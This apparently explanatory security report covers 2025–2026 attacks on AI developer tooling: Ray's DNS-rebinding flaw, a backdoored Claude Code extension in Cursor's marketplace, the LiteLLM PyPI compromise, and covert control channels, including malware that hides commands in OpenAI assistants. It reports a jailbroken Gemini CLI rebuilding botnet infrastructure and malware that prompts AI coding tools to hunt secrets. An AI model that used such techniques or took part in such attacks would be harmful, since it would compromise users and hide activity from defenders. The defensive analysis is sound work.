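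### A web page that reaches the laptop

CVE-2025-62593, which became public in November 2025, put people at risk even if they had followed the instruction that ShadowRay's victims ignored.

Larkmoor's engineers run a small copy of Ray on their laptops to test a program before sending it to the cluster. By default that copy accepts connections only from the laptop itself, so someone on the internet cannot connect to it, and a scan of the company's addresses would not find it. But the browser on the same laptop runs code from every website the engineer visits.

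A malicious page had to get past two safeguards. The first was the browser's same-origin policy, which restricts how a page from one site can exchange data with another site. The second was a check in Ray itself. Each web request carries a label naming the software that sent it, and Ray rejected requests whose label began with "Mozilla", as browsers' labels do.

*CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains how researchers got past both the label check and the same-origin policy. Web standards allow a page's code to change the label. Firefox and Safari followed the standard, but Chrome did not, so the attack failed there. To get past the same-origin policy, the researchers used DNS rebinding. DNS translates a site's name into a numerical address. When the engineer opens the malicious page, the name leads to the attacker's server. The attacker then changes the record so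 that the name leads to the engineer's own laptop. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats the laptop as part of the same site and delivers the page's next request to Ray, which runs the job inside it.

The engineer would only have to open the page or visit a respectable site that displayed a malicious advertisement, without clicking on anything.

Blocking incoming connections from the internet was no protection, because the browser fetched the attack itself over an outgoing connection that any firewall would allow. GajShield, which sells firewalls, points out that a browser on a company laptop can often reach internal clusters too, so the same method could submit a job to a training cluster that outsiders cannot contact. At Larkmoor, compromising the laptop would be enough to give the attacker the engineer's GitHub token.

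The official entry rates the flaw 9.4 out of 10, or critical, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* lowers it to "Important" because the victim has to visit a page and the rebinding has to succeed. The researchers' advisory, which appears in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-520*, traces the flaw to Ray's "longstanding decision" not to authenticate the job interface. Saglam does not make that claim but recommends turning on token authentication. A malicious page can neither read nor guess the token, so Ray would reject its request.

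### A faulty attempt and a federal deadline

Version 2.52.0 replaced the label check with proper controls on requests from browsers. piwheels' *ray*, a release list for the Python package, dates that version to 21 November 2025, five days before the advisory came out. Godinho, in *RondoDox Botnet*, reports that decoys run by the security-ratings company Bitsight recorded a botnet called RondoDox trying to exploit the flaw on 24 November, between the release and the advisory. He counted 174 different flaws that the botnet targeted over nine months.

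RondoDox's attempt could not have worked, because it labelled its request with a string beginning "Mozilla", which Ray's old check was designed to reject. The operators had evidently seen the published research without understanding it. They were sending requests straight from a server, so they had no need to imitate a browser. An ordinary job request would have been enough against an exposed cluster without a token. Field Effect cites RondoDox as evidence of how quickly attackers adopted the flaw but does not mention the error. The episode is good evidence that criminals follow new research on Ray, but it does not show that this botnet broke into anything.

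Nine months later, on 17 August 2026, CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Federal civilian agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* notes that CISA published no details of the attacks and listed ransomware use as unknown. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many attacks there were, who carried them out or whether the victims were laptops or clusters. Anyscale called the listing accurate.

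The order also shows what critics had wanted for the older flaw. CISA could name a version and a date, and an agency could check whether it had complied. The directive behind the order sets out when agencies must check whether someone got in before the update. This matters a great deal for Ray, because a task that fetches new instructions every 15 minutes would survive an upgrade.

According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), the new browser controls blocked requests that submitted or changed something, but not requests to delete. In Ray 2.53.0 and earlier, a malicious page could delete jobs or shut down the part of Ray that serves models if the dashboard was reachable. The page could not run code this way, but a team might lose days of training. Version 2.54.0 fixed this in February 2026.

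### The slow arrival of tokens

Saglam's announcement described the access token in version 2.52.0 as "opt-out", meaning on by default, but the released version left it off.

Jonathan Leitschuh, a security researcher, objected to that default, and the security company VulnCheck filed a CVE based on his report. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351 Detail* preserves the original text, which scored the insecure default 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The entry lasted less than a week. OpenCVE (2025), which tracks changes to the catalogue, records that it was rejected on 2 December at the request of MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme. The stated reason was that the entry did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". A week later the programme added a second reason, that the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

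These reasons are hard to reconcile. One is that the open interface is acceptable because the vendor says it is, and the other is that it is a problem the catalogue already covers. Defenders had only the 2023 entry to work from. If the new entry had survived, it could have listed the first release with tokens on by default as the fixed version, which would have given scanners something to check for.

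That release has taken a while. The table gives the main steps.

| Ray version | Released | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.52.0 | November 2025 | Tokens available but off by default; new browser controls |
| 2.54.0 | February 2026 | Browser controls also cover deletion |
| 2.59.0 | October 2026 | Tokens on by default for local clusters |
| 2.61 | Not out by the end of November 2026 | Tokens on by default for all clusters |

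In Ray 2.59, a program that starts its own local cluster gets a token automatically, according to Ray's token guide. When an engineer starts a head node by hand, Ray uses a token only if one already exists on that machine. Otherwise, it logs a warning and starts without protection. From 2.61, according to Ray's guide to the coming version, the head node will not start without a token unless the operator has explicitly switched tokens off.

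At the end of November 2026, PyPI listed 2.60.1 as the current version. A cluster of many machines, the kind that ShadowRay's attackers valued most, can therefore still accept jobs from anyone who can reach it, unless its operator has turned on tokens. Larkmoor's operator would have to do this by hand and copy the token to every machine and every engineer's laptop.

Requiring a token is a large improvement over an open interface because an attacker must first steal access, but this token is easy to steal and awkward to replace. Ray stores it as plain text in a standard place on every machine in the cluster, so a malicious package inside one training job could probably read it. Ray also sends the token over unencrypted HTTP, so anyone able to watch the traffic can copy it. Ray's guide recommends adding encryption for this reason.

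The stolen copy would keep working until Larkmoor restarted the cluster with a new token, because Ray's tokens do not expire and a running cluster keeps the same one. If Larkmoor's intern lost a laptop, the company could not cancel only the intern's access. It would have to restart the cluster and give everyone else the new token. It would also struggle to work out whose copy an intruder had used, since all the copies are identical.

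Teams that run Ray on Kubernetes have a better option. From version 2.55.0, Ray can leave access decisions to Kubernetes, which checks what each account is allowed to do, so an intern and the head of training can have different permissions. Some distributors also now set up the closed network themselves instead of leaving it to customers. Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, for example, creates one around Ray clusters by default in version 3.0.

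### Langflow and MLflow

Ray was one of three AI tools that CISA added to its catalogue in August 2026. CISA added Langflow on 4 August, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Teams use Langflow to assemble AI applications from ready-made steps, and its server runs them. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-9198, that let outsiders run code without logging in by combining several functions of the server's interface. The same announcement covered N-central, an RMM product.

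The third tool was MLflow, which teams use to record experiments and store models. CISA listed its flaw, CVE-2026-64849, on 19 August, in a notice that GajShield reproduces. The flaw is a server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. As in the attack on Ray through a browser, a trusted machine sends requests to places the attacker may not be able to reach directly.

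CISA's three listings in one month show that attackers look for this kind of opening well beyond Ray. They are a small sample, though, and MLflow is not a scheduler. The entries confirm attacks but don't include the number of attacks or the victims' names. AI teams often install such tools for convenience on machines that hold valuable data. An interface that runs code for its users will also run it for anyone who gets past the login or, if there is no login, anyone who can reach the interface.

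Ray stands out for how long its opening stayed in dispute. Langflow's flaw was catalogued as an ordinary defect affecting versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, so a scanner can check for those versions. Ray's entry, CVE-2023-48022, still has no such range three years after its number was issued.

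## Altered editor extensions and model gateways

An access token, which can stop a stranger from submitting a job to Ray, does not protect against malicious code inside software that a team has already chosen to run. In 2026 attackers altered two programs that many AI developers use, the model gateway LiteLLM and the editor extension for Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. The altered versions reached users through the programs' usual distribution channels.

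### Full permissions and automatic updates

An extension has the editor's full permissions because operating systems mostly grant permissions to user accounts, not to individual programs. At Larkmoor, even a code-formatting extension could read the engineer's GitHub token and send it elsewhere. Phorion, which sells security software for Macs, says in *macOS Paradox Stealer used in Solidity Open VSX Extension Attack* that these inherited permissions make extensions an attractive way into a company.

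A library is even less separate from the program that uses it, because Python loads LiteLLM's code into the gateway's own process, where it shares the gateway's memory, files and network access. Larkmoor could apply least privilege by running the gateway under an account that cannot reach the training data, but the gateway would still need the AI providers' keys to forward requests.

When extensions update automatically, an engineer who once decided to trust a publisher receives every later version without making that decision again. The editor regularly checks its marketplace for new versions of installed extensions, then downloads and loads them, usually without a prompt. According to a 2025 Anthropic advisory, which GitLab reproduces in its database of software flaws, Claude Code updates itself at launch and also updates its editor extensions.

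Many teams receive new versions of Python packages automatically, even though the packages don't update themselves in the background. If a build script requests LiteLLM without naming a version, the installer fetches the newest one whenever it sets up a fresh machine. Developers can prevent this by pinning the package, which means naming an exact version. But with pinning, or with an editor's updates switched off, security fixes arrive late or never.

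Attackers had used extension marketplaces before. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes a 2025 case in which a developer installed a counterfeit extension for Solidity, a programming language for cryptocurrency contracts. The counterfeit copied the real extension's logo and description and ranked fourth in the search results, while the real one ranked eighth. It installed ScreenConnect, which the attackers used to deliver password-stealing malware. The developer might have avoided the theft by checking the listing more carefully.

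An extension can pass inspection and then become malicious through an update. The Hacker News' *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Uses Ethereum to Keep Its Command Server Alive* (2025) reports on another Solidity extension, which its publisher released as a harmless program on 31 October 2025 and turned into malware the next day. It had reached 14,000 downloads by then, though John Tuckner of the security company Secure Annex thinks the publisher probably inflated the count.

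Attackers can also take over an honest developer's extension. In the same month, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), developers had accidentally left publishing tokens in public code. A thief could have used some of these tokens to publish or modify extensions under the developers' names. The attackers who targeted Claude Code's users in 2026 did not need Anthropic's publishing token.

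### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor is an AI code editor built on the open-source code behind Visual Studio Code. Microsoft's terms restrict its extension marketplace to Microsoft products, so Cursor runs its own, which draws on the public registry Open VSX.

On 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, Cursor's marketplace supplied altered copies of the Claude Code extension. Cursor first warned about version 2.1.313 and later added 2.1.312. By its count, at most 5,000 users requested the affected copies during those 11 hours. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) points out that this figure counts possible deliveries, not confirmed infections. The figure also does not separate people who installed the extension that day from people whose editor updated it for them.

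The altered extension appeared under the genuine Claude Code listing, with Anthropic's real identifier. Anthropic did not build the altered version, and it told Microsoft that nobody had compromised its systems. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, another security company, said that checking the publisher's name "doesn't help when the publisher is real". Some coverage misleadingly called the extension a fake. For example, the headline of Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) describes a malicious extension posing as Claude Code.

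Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explained how the copies got there. Fireworks AI, a company that Cursor used to train and run models, had exposed an access key that Cursor had issued it for a shared storage area. The key only allowed reading, but the storage held records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025, and some of those records contained working credentials. The attacker used them to enter several of Cursor's internal services. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor's monitoring detected the activity and the company began replacing credentials, but the attacker already had one that worked on the marketplace.

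The attacker used that credential to put the altered extension directly on the marketplace's cache, a store of copies that speeds up downloads. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's description of this step. Anthropic's precautions made no difference because the attacker replaced the file after Anthropic's part in publishing it had ended.

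### What the altered extension did

Phorion gives the best technical account, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*. The attackers added a block of code to the start of the extension's main file and left the rest unchanged, so Claude Code seemed to work normally. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, even if the user never opened Claude Code or typed anything.

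The attackers wanted to log in through SSH, a standard service for running commands on a remote machine. SSH lets users log in with a cryptographic key instead of a password, and each account has a file listing the keys it accepts. The malware added the attackers' key to that file, which it could edit because the file belongs to the user. It then opened a reverse tunnel to the attackers' server.

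If the tunnel dropped, the malware tried to reconnect about once a minute, and closing the editor did not stop it. It also set itself to restart after a reboot. On Macs it used a startup file with a name resembling Apple's own, on Windows a scheduled task or the Startup folder, and on Linux a scheduled job. Microsoft's analysis of 30 October, which Mynavi News summarises, confirmed the added key, the tunnel and the attempts at persistence.

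The malware also sent the attackers a description of the machine, including the username, the public IP address and the email address the developer used for Git, the program that tracks changes to source code. More unusually, it sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. Environment variables are named settings that programs read when they start, and developers often store access tokens in them.

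The variable names alone would still have been useful. A laptop with variables for a cloud account and a package registry is a better target than one with none, and Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, said the list would show the attackers which machines to go after first. The attackers could then have logged in and taken the values by hand. Cursor warned for the same reason that the limited data collection doesn't rule out later theft through the backdoor, according to Help Net Security.

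### Why the backdoor often failed

A key and a tunnel are useful only if the laptop's SSH service is on, and it is normally off on Macs and Windows computers. The malware tried to turn the service on but failed on most machines.

On a Mac, the malware first checked whether remote login was off, but it lacked administrator rights and got an error message. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* explains that the code would continue only if the output contained the word "Off", which the error message did not. On Windows, the malware tried to install Microsoft's SSH server through a Unix program that a standard Windows computer doesn't have.

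Turning on SSH requires administrator rights. According to Cursor, the extension lacked those rights on most of these machines, so better code alone would not have been enough there. The limits of an ordinary user account helped block SSH access, but they did not protect the user's own files and tokens. Malware could have copied those without SSH or administrator rights.

Despite the mistakes, the backdoor could work on a Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login. Hall warned that it would also start working if the owner turned the service on later. Even where no login was possible, the malware installed its startup items and sent its reports.

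Cursor removed the altered copies and shut down the whole marketplace. It also got the hosting company to take the attackers' server offline, which ended both the tunnels and the reports. Cursor found no other altered extensions and reopened the marketplace after rebuilding it. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* dates the last malicious activity Cursor detected to 1 November, three days after the altered extension appeared.

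### The dispute over Open VSX

According to the first reports, the altered extension was also on Open VSX, which would have put users of Windsurf and several other editors that rely on that registry at risk. Phorion and the research group OpenSourceMalware both said they had found version 2.1.313 there. According to COINTURK's *Claude Code eklentisindeki arka kapı geliştiriciler için risk oluşturdu*, OpenSourceMalware had confirmed the malicious code in the Open VSX copy but could not tell how it got in. Sharma disputed this on 30 October and described an attack on Cursor's own marketplace. Cursor's investigation supported Sharma's account and found that the attack had not compromised Open VSX.

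Cursor is probably right. It describes a specific mechanism, in which the altered file was placed on its own cache and the Open VSX registry behind the cache was untouched. This could also explain the researchers' reports, because Cursor's marketplace draws on Open VSX, and someone who downloaded the extension through Cursor could easily have assumed that the altered file came from the registry. Cursor also had little to gain from clearing Open VSX, since that left the fault with what it called "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate".

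Cursor does not run Open VSX, however, and two groups of researchers contradicted its account. The registry's download records would be better evidence than Cursor's account or the researchers' reports. Developers who installed version 2.1.313 from Open VSX that day lose little by making the same checks as Cursor's users. The engineer at Larkmoor uses Microsoft's editor and marketplace, and the marketplace did not carry the altered version.

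### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Seven months earlier, the attack on LiteLLM had begun with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that checks code and containers for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy in their build pipelines, as LiteLLM did.

TeamPCP gained control of Trivy's releases on 19 March 2026. HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* describes how the group replaced existing versions with malicious ones. On GitHub, a version number is usually a tag, a label attached to one state of the code that anyone with enough access can move to another. A pipeline that requested one of these versions by its tag therefore received TeamPCP's code, even though nobody had edited the pipeline.

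LiteLLM's pipeline ran the altered Trivy scanner, which exposed the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and a note from Google's open-source security team, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2026-2144*, both trace the attack to Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written during the investigation, says only that the developers believe Trivy was the origin and that a maintainer's PyPI account may have been compromised. PyPI's later explanation, that the attackers had a token, is more specific and comes from the organisation that issued the token.

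A scanner doesn't need a publishing token, so LiteLLM could have scanned its code in one job and published from another, with the token available only to the second. The altered scanner could then have run without finding the token. LiteLLM's developers seem to have concluded the same, since the pipeline they built after the attack isolates its environments and separates releases from other work.

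On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The PyPI packages no longer matched the main source on GitHub, where LiteLLM's developers found no malicious code, so a customer who read that source that morning would have seen nothing unusual.

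### The three stages of the payload

Both versions carried malware that worked in three stages. The first stage searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and credentials for the three largest cloud providers, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. On a gateway server, the environment variables often include the AI providers' keys. Unlike the malware in the Claude Code extension, this malware took the variables' values.

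In the second stage, the malware tried to spread through Kubernetes. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, says the altered release spreads to Kubernetes clusters. Programs running under Kubernetes often receive a token for communicating with it. If the token has broad permissions, the program can have Kubernetes start containers on other machines, much as ShadowRay's attackers used Ray to place tasks on every worker. The malware could not spread this way with a token that can only read the gateway's own settings.

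The third stage installed a lasting backdoor, which Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes as able to run code the attackers sent later. Xygeni sells software supply chain security, and LiteLLM's own notice describes only credential theft. But the notice tells users to look for traffic to a second suspicious address, which imitates the name of Checkmarx, a security company. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring software, lists Checkmarx among TeamPCP's earlier victims in the same campaign.

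The two versions triggered the malware differently. In 1.82.7, the attackers hid it in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway server, so it ran when a program loaded that file. A developer who used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models would probably not have triggered it.

Version 1.82.8 also put a small file in the folder of installed packages, where Python reads files of this type whenever it starts. These files normally tell Python where else to find code, but they can also contain instructions for it to run. The malware therefore ran whenever someone started a program using that Python installation, even one that had nothing to do with LiteLLM.

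This more aggressive method also exposed the attack. The malware started new Python processes, each of which read the file and started the malware again. The processes multiplied until a computer at FutureSearch crashed, and staff there found the cause. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* dates the discovery to 11:48 UTC, less than an hour after 1.82.8 appeared. The attack might have gone unnoticed for longer if the attackers had stopped at 1.82.7.

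The attackers tried to slow the response. Hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public GitHub discussion of the problem, and someone using a maintainer's account closed it as "not planned". Both actions made it harder for other users to learn that the package was dangerous. The use of a maintainer's account also suggests that the attackers had more than a PyPI token.

### How long the altered versions were available

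LiteLLM says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* puts it at about three hours. PyPI runs the registry and so has the records. It measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked further downloads.

PyPI's figure for the time to quarantine is the best one to use. LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes cannot be right, because it would put the quarantine at 11:19, before FutureSearch had discovered anything. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and acted 1 hour and 12 minutes later. The longer estimate is closer, but it puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost half an hour later than PyPI's figures imply if PyPI counted from the upload of version 1.82.7.

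Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*, from LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, repeated the 40-minute estimate. This error could mislead a team that searches its logs for only that period. But LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check, and the altered versions had been deleted by 16:00.

### Who received them

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the altered versions. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned and took whatever version was newest. These figures are good evidence that unpinned installation is widespread, but much weaker evidence of the number of victims, because one build pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times in a morning and some downloads probably came from automated copying and scanning.

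Some people who received the malware had never chosen to install LiteLLM. Other packages, including frameworks for building AI agents, depend on LiteLLM and install it automatically. A developer could update one of those packages and receive the malware without seeing LiteLLM's name.

Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because LiteLLM's developers had pinned the versions of everything inside it. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service and anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier were also unaffected. Larkmoor installs the gateway from PyPI, so its exposure would have depended on whether its script specified a version and whether anyone ran the script that morning.

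FutureSearch is known to have received the malware because it crashed one of the company's machines. FutureSearch reported that none of its users were affected. Other victims are harder to identify from the outside, because a company may find a stolen cloud key in use weeks later without connecting it to a package that one of its build machines installed for a few minutes in March.

The campaign also reached telnyx, a package developers use to add phone calls and text messages to their programs. Attackers published altered versions on 27 March, and PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine the package. PyPI traces this attack to Trivy too. It describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers, and attackers use those tokens to alter more packages. Most malicious packages on PyPI are new ones with misleading names that have to attract victims, whereas an established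 package already has users when attackers alter it.

### Whose trust the attackers used

In both cases, the attackers used credentials that Cursor and LiteLLM had placed within reach of an outside supplier. Cursor shared records containing credentials with Fireworks, and LiteLLM let Trivy run where the publishing token was available. The final users did not fall for a trick, since Cursor's users asked for Anthropic's extension and LiteLLM's users asked for LiteLLM.

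LiteLLM could have stopped its attackers by better protecting the valid token they used to publish through the normal process. It has since moved to short-lived publishing tokens, as PyPI recommends. Anthropic could not have prevented the change to its extension by securing its own account, because the attackers made the change on a server that Cursor controlled. Developers therefore also depend on the security of the marketplaces that distribute their software.

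PyPI recommends that users protect themselves with a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in, say, the last three days. This would have kept out both altered versions of LiteLLM, because PyPI removed them within hours. A cooldown can also delay urgent fixes, so some update tools make an exception for those.

A stronger objection is that nobody will notice a new version is malicious until somebody installs it. PyPI expects security researchers to catch malicious releases by scanning them, but the warning about LiteLLM came from an ordinary user whose computer crashed. If everyone had waited three days, that warning might have come three days later. The delay is still clearly worthwhile for a single company, because most others will not wait. The delay is less certain to help against an attack like the one on Cursor, where the attackers controlled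 the files the marketplace supplied and might have been able to attach them to an older version number.

### What uninstalling leaves behind

Removing the altered Claude Code extension did not end the attackers' access. The malware had placed separate scripts on the machine, which kept running without the extension, and the attackers' key remained in the user's list of authorized SSH keys. Taking the attackers' server offline closed the tunnel, but the key would still work for anyone who held the matching private key and could reach the laptop's SSH service another way. Cursor published clean-up scripts for Macs and Windows, and the key's label so that users could find the key. It advised owners to consider rebuilding affected machines.

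Phorion suggested checking whether someone had logged in by searching the SSH logs for logins that appeared to come from the laptop itself. A login through the tunnel looks local because the last part of the connection starts on the laptop, so a search only for unfamiliar outside addresses would miss it.

LiteLLM's users had to look for the added startup file and signs of the backdoor, but dealing with the stolen credentials was more work. The malware had already sent their credentials away, so LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen, including those unrelated to the gateway.

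Checking which version is installed today is not enough, because a later update would have replaced the altered one. The problem is worst in build pipelines. GitHub deletes its hosted runners after each job, so if one installed the malware with LiteLLM on 24 March, there was no machine left to examine. The job's secrets could still have reached the attackers. LiteLLM therefore published scripts from its users that search old pipeline logs for the version numbers of the two altered releases.

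## How attackers hide their control channels

Malware on a developer's laptop usually needs further instructions, because its makers cannot know in advance what each machine holds. A covert control channel carries these instructions disguised as traffic the victim's network already carries, such as visits to a code-hosting site or calls to an AI provider.

A control channel is separate from data theft and persistence, though the same malware often includes all three. In the altered Claude Code extension, the reverse tunnel was the control channel, the startup items provided persistence, and sending out the names of environment variables was data theft.

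### Why the connection starts inside

Firewalls and home routers usually refuse connections that begin outside the network but allow almost any that begin inside, because people need to browse the web. Malware therefore opens the connection itself, and the attacker's commands come back in the reply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates, based on judgement rather than measurement, that an attacker's control traffic has a 90% chance of success (range 80% to 100%) at a small or medium-sized firm, partly because few such firms restrict outgoing traffic to an approved list.

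A defender who learns the address of an attacker's server can block it. Attacker traffic sent through a service the victim already uses is harder to block, because large services use many numerical addresses and change them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running AI agents on Kubernetes, therefore recommends rules based on names. But a name covers every customer of the service. If Larkmoor blocked GitHub by name, it would stop its own build pipeline along with the attacker's traffic.

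Encryption also makes control channels harder to detect. Unless Larkmoor decrypts the traffic, its firewall can record that a laptop contacted GitHub but not which page it requested or whose account it used.

### Tunnels, relays and public notes

The Claude Code extension used the most direct channel, a reverse tunnel to a rented server. Attackers can also run tunnels through a large network company such as Cloudflare, so that the victim's machine appears to contact Cloudflare. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes an intruder who controlled eight computers in a dental clinic this way until firewalls and antivirus programs began blocking the tunnels.

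The blocking worked, but the intruder then had Google's AI agent Gemini CLI move the operation to a new server, which took only six minutes. The infected machines now checked for commands every five seconds, at web paths that TrendAI's researchers think imitated calls to an AI service.

A genuine remote-support product comes with a channel already built, since a rogue ScreenConnect client uses a relay just as an approved one does.

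Some attackers post instructions on a public page that their malware reads at intervals. In the Ray attacks, hijacked clusters fetched a script from GitLab every 15 minutes. The page may hold only the current address of the real control server. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes malware called PoeLLM that found its server through a poem in a file on GitHub. The malware took four words from fixed places in the poem and used a built-in dictionary to turn each into a number. The four numbers formed the server's address.

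Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the network company Lumen, counted more than 3,400 infected servers, most of which appeared to run vulnerable versions of AI programs such as LiteLLM. The operator had changed the four words 11 times since April 2026, each time sending the infected machines to a new server. Three of the 12 control servers were still active when Lumen published its report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. Blocking individual servers would not have stopped the malware from looking up the next one.

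The Yoba malware used a longer chain of public services (Help Net Security, *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude*, 2026). It downloaded a Telegram channel's profile picture and generated a domain name from part of the image. It then looked up that domain through Google's encrypted DNS service and received an encrypted link to a file on a public hosting site. A company that watches only its own DNS server would have missed the lookup.

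### The Nx attack and the victims' own accounts

In August 2025 attackers moved stolen data out through their victims' GitHub accounts. The accounts carried no commands back, so they were not a control channel, but the attackers hid the traffic in the same way.

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installations a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's own account of an attack on the tool, describes how an outsider put commands in the title of a proposed change to Nx on GitHub. A workflow that checked titles ran those commands with permission to modify the repository. GitHub had made read-only permission the default for new repositories in 2023, but Nx's older repository had kept the broader setting. The attacker used this access to run the publishing workflow with a replacement script that stole the token for releasing Nx on npm.

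Malicious versions of Nx were on npm for four hours on 26 August. When a developer installed one, it searched the machine for credentials and used GitHub's own command-line program to upload them to a new public repository under the developer's login. Developers' laptops routinely send files to GitHub this way, so the upload looked like ordinary traffic. The attackers needed no server to receive the data because anyone could read the public repositories.

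Other criminals could also read the stolen data because the malware encoded it but didn't encrypt it, according to GitGuardian (2025), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials. GitGuardian found 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half still worked when it checked. npm offered the malicious packages for four hours, but uploads containing secrets continued for about 15 hours because developers were still running copies they had already installed.

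The malware also prompted AI coding tools on the victims' machines to search for valuable files. Only 95 of the 366 machines where it tried this produced the requested list. GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals by the AI tools.

GitHub soon deleted most of the repositories, but that did not revoke the tokens inside them. On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets. They very likely did this through GitHub's API, without using the victims' machines, in which case nothing on the victims' networks could have detected it.

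### CanisterWorm's address on a blockchain

Attackers can lose a control channel when GitHub deletes a repository or a hosting company switches off a server. In March 2026 TeamPCP tried a channel that no single company was supposed to be able to remove. In *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*, Eriksen (2026) reports that the security company Aikido detected the group's worm, CanisterWorm, on 20 March, the day after the group altered the Trivy scanner. By then the worm had spread to 47 npm packages.

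A canister is a small program that runs on the Internet Computer, a blockchain-based network spread over many machines. TeamPCP's canister held only a web address. The malware waited five minutes before first contacting the canister, which is longer than many automated tests watch a suspicious program. It then checked the canister about every 50 minutes. When the address changed, the malware downloaded the file at the new address and ran it. The attackers could stop the downloads by changing the address to a YouTube link.

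The malware also installed itself on Linux machines as a background service that started again whenever the machine restarted. The service's name resembled that of a tool for the PostgreSQL database.

When Eriksen first examined the canister, it pointed to a music video. Over the following weekend, TeamPCP used the same infrastructure to deliver a program designed to wipe machines set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The attackers could switch from the video to the wiper without altering the malware on infected machines. Eriksen said there was no reliable way to tell whether the wiper had destroyed any data.

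The worm's canister was gone by the night of Sunday 22 March, two days after Aikido detected the worm, although Krebs on Security described canisters as resistant to takedown and reachable for as long as their operators pay the fees. "It wasn't as reliable/untouchable as they expected," Eriksen said in an Ars Technica story reposted in Creative Collaboration's *Self-propagating malware poisons open source software and wipes Iran-based machines* (2026).

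Most companies could also have blocked the channel without interrupting any work, because the malware reached the canister through an ordinary web address. The same is true of other blockchain channels, at least for companies with no business in cryptocurrency. Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026) describes SmartLoader, malware that was hidden in copied repositories for AI tools and read its server's address from the Polygon blockchain through public access services.

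### SesameOp and OpenAI's stored messages

An AI provider's address is much harder for an AI team to block. Microsoft described the best-documented attack of this kind in a November 2025 report on an intrusion at an unnamed organisation. Its incident-response team found the control program, which it called SesameOp, in July 2025. By then the attackers had been inside for several months, and Microsoft judged that they wanted long-term access for espionage.

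The attackers hijacked several utilities from Visual Studio, Microsoft's development program (not the Visual Studio Code editor). When a program built on Microsoft's .NET platform starts, it can read a settings file that names a library to load. The attackers supplied such a file and a malicious library, so a legitimate utility ran their code with its main file unchanged. The hijacked utilities then relayed commands to web shells, small programs on a web server that run whatever an intruder sends.

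Investigators searched for other Visual Studio utilities loading unusual libraries and found SesameOp, which connected the hidden internal network to the outside.

The SesameOp malware used OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building custom AI assistants. OpenAI stored each assistant's settings and messages on its servers. The malware carried the key to an OpenAI account, where it and the attackers left messages for each other.

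SesameOp first looked in the account for a storage object named after the infected machine, and created one if it found none. It then fetched the account's list of assistants. An assistant's description normally explains its purpose, but here it held one of three labels. The first meant SesameOp should read a waiting time from a stored message and pause. The second meant a message contained a command. SesameOp fetched that message, deleted both the message and the assistant, then decrypted the command and ran it on the victim's machine. It then posted the result as a new message and created an assistant with the third label, which showed the attackers that a result was ready.

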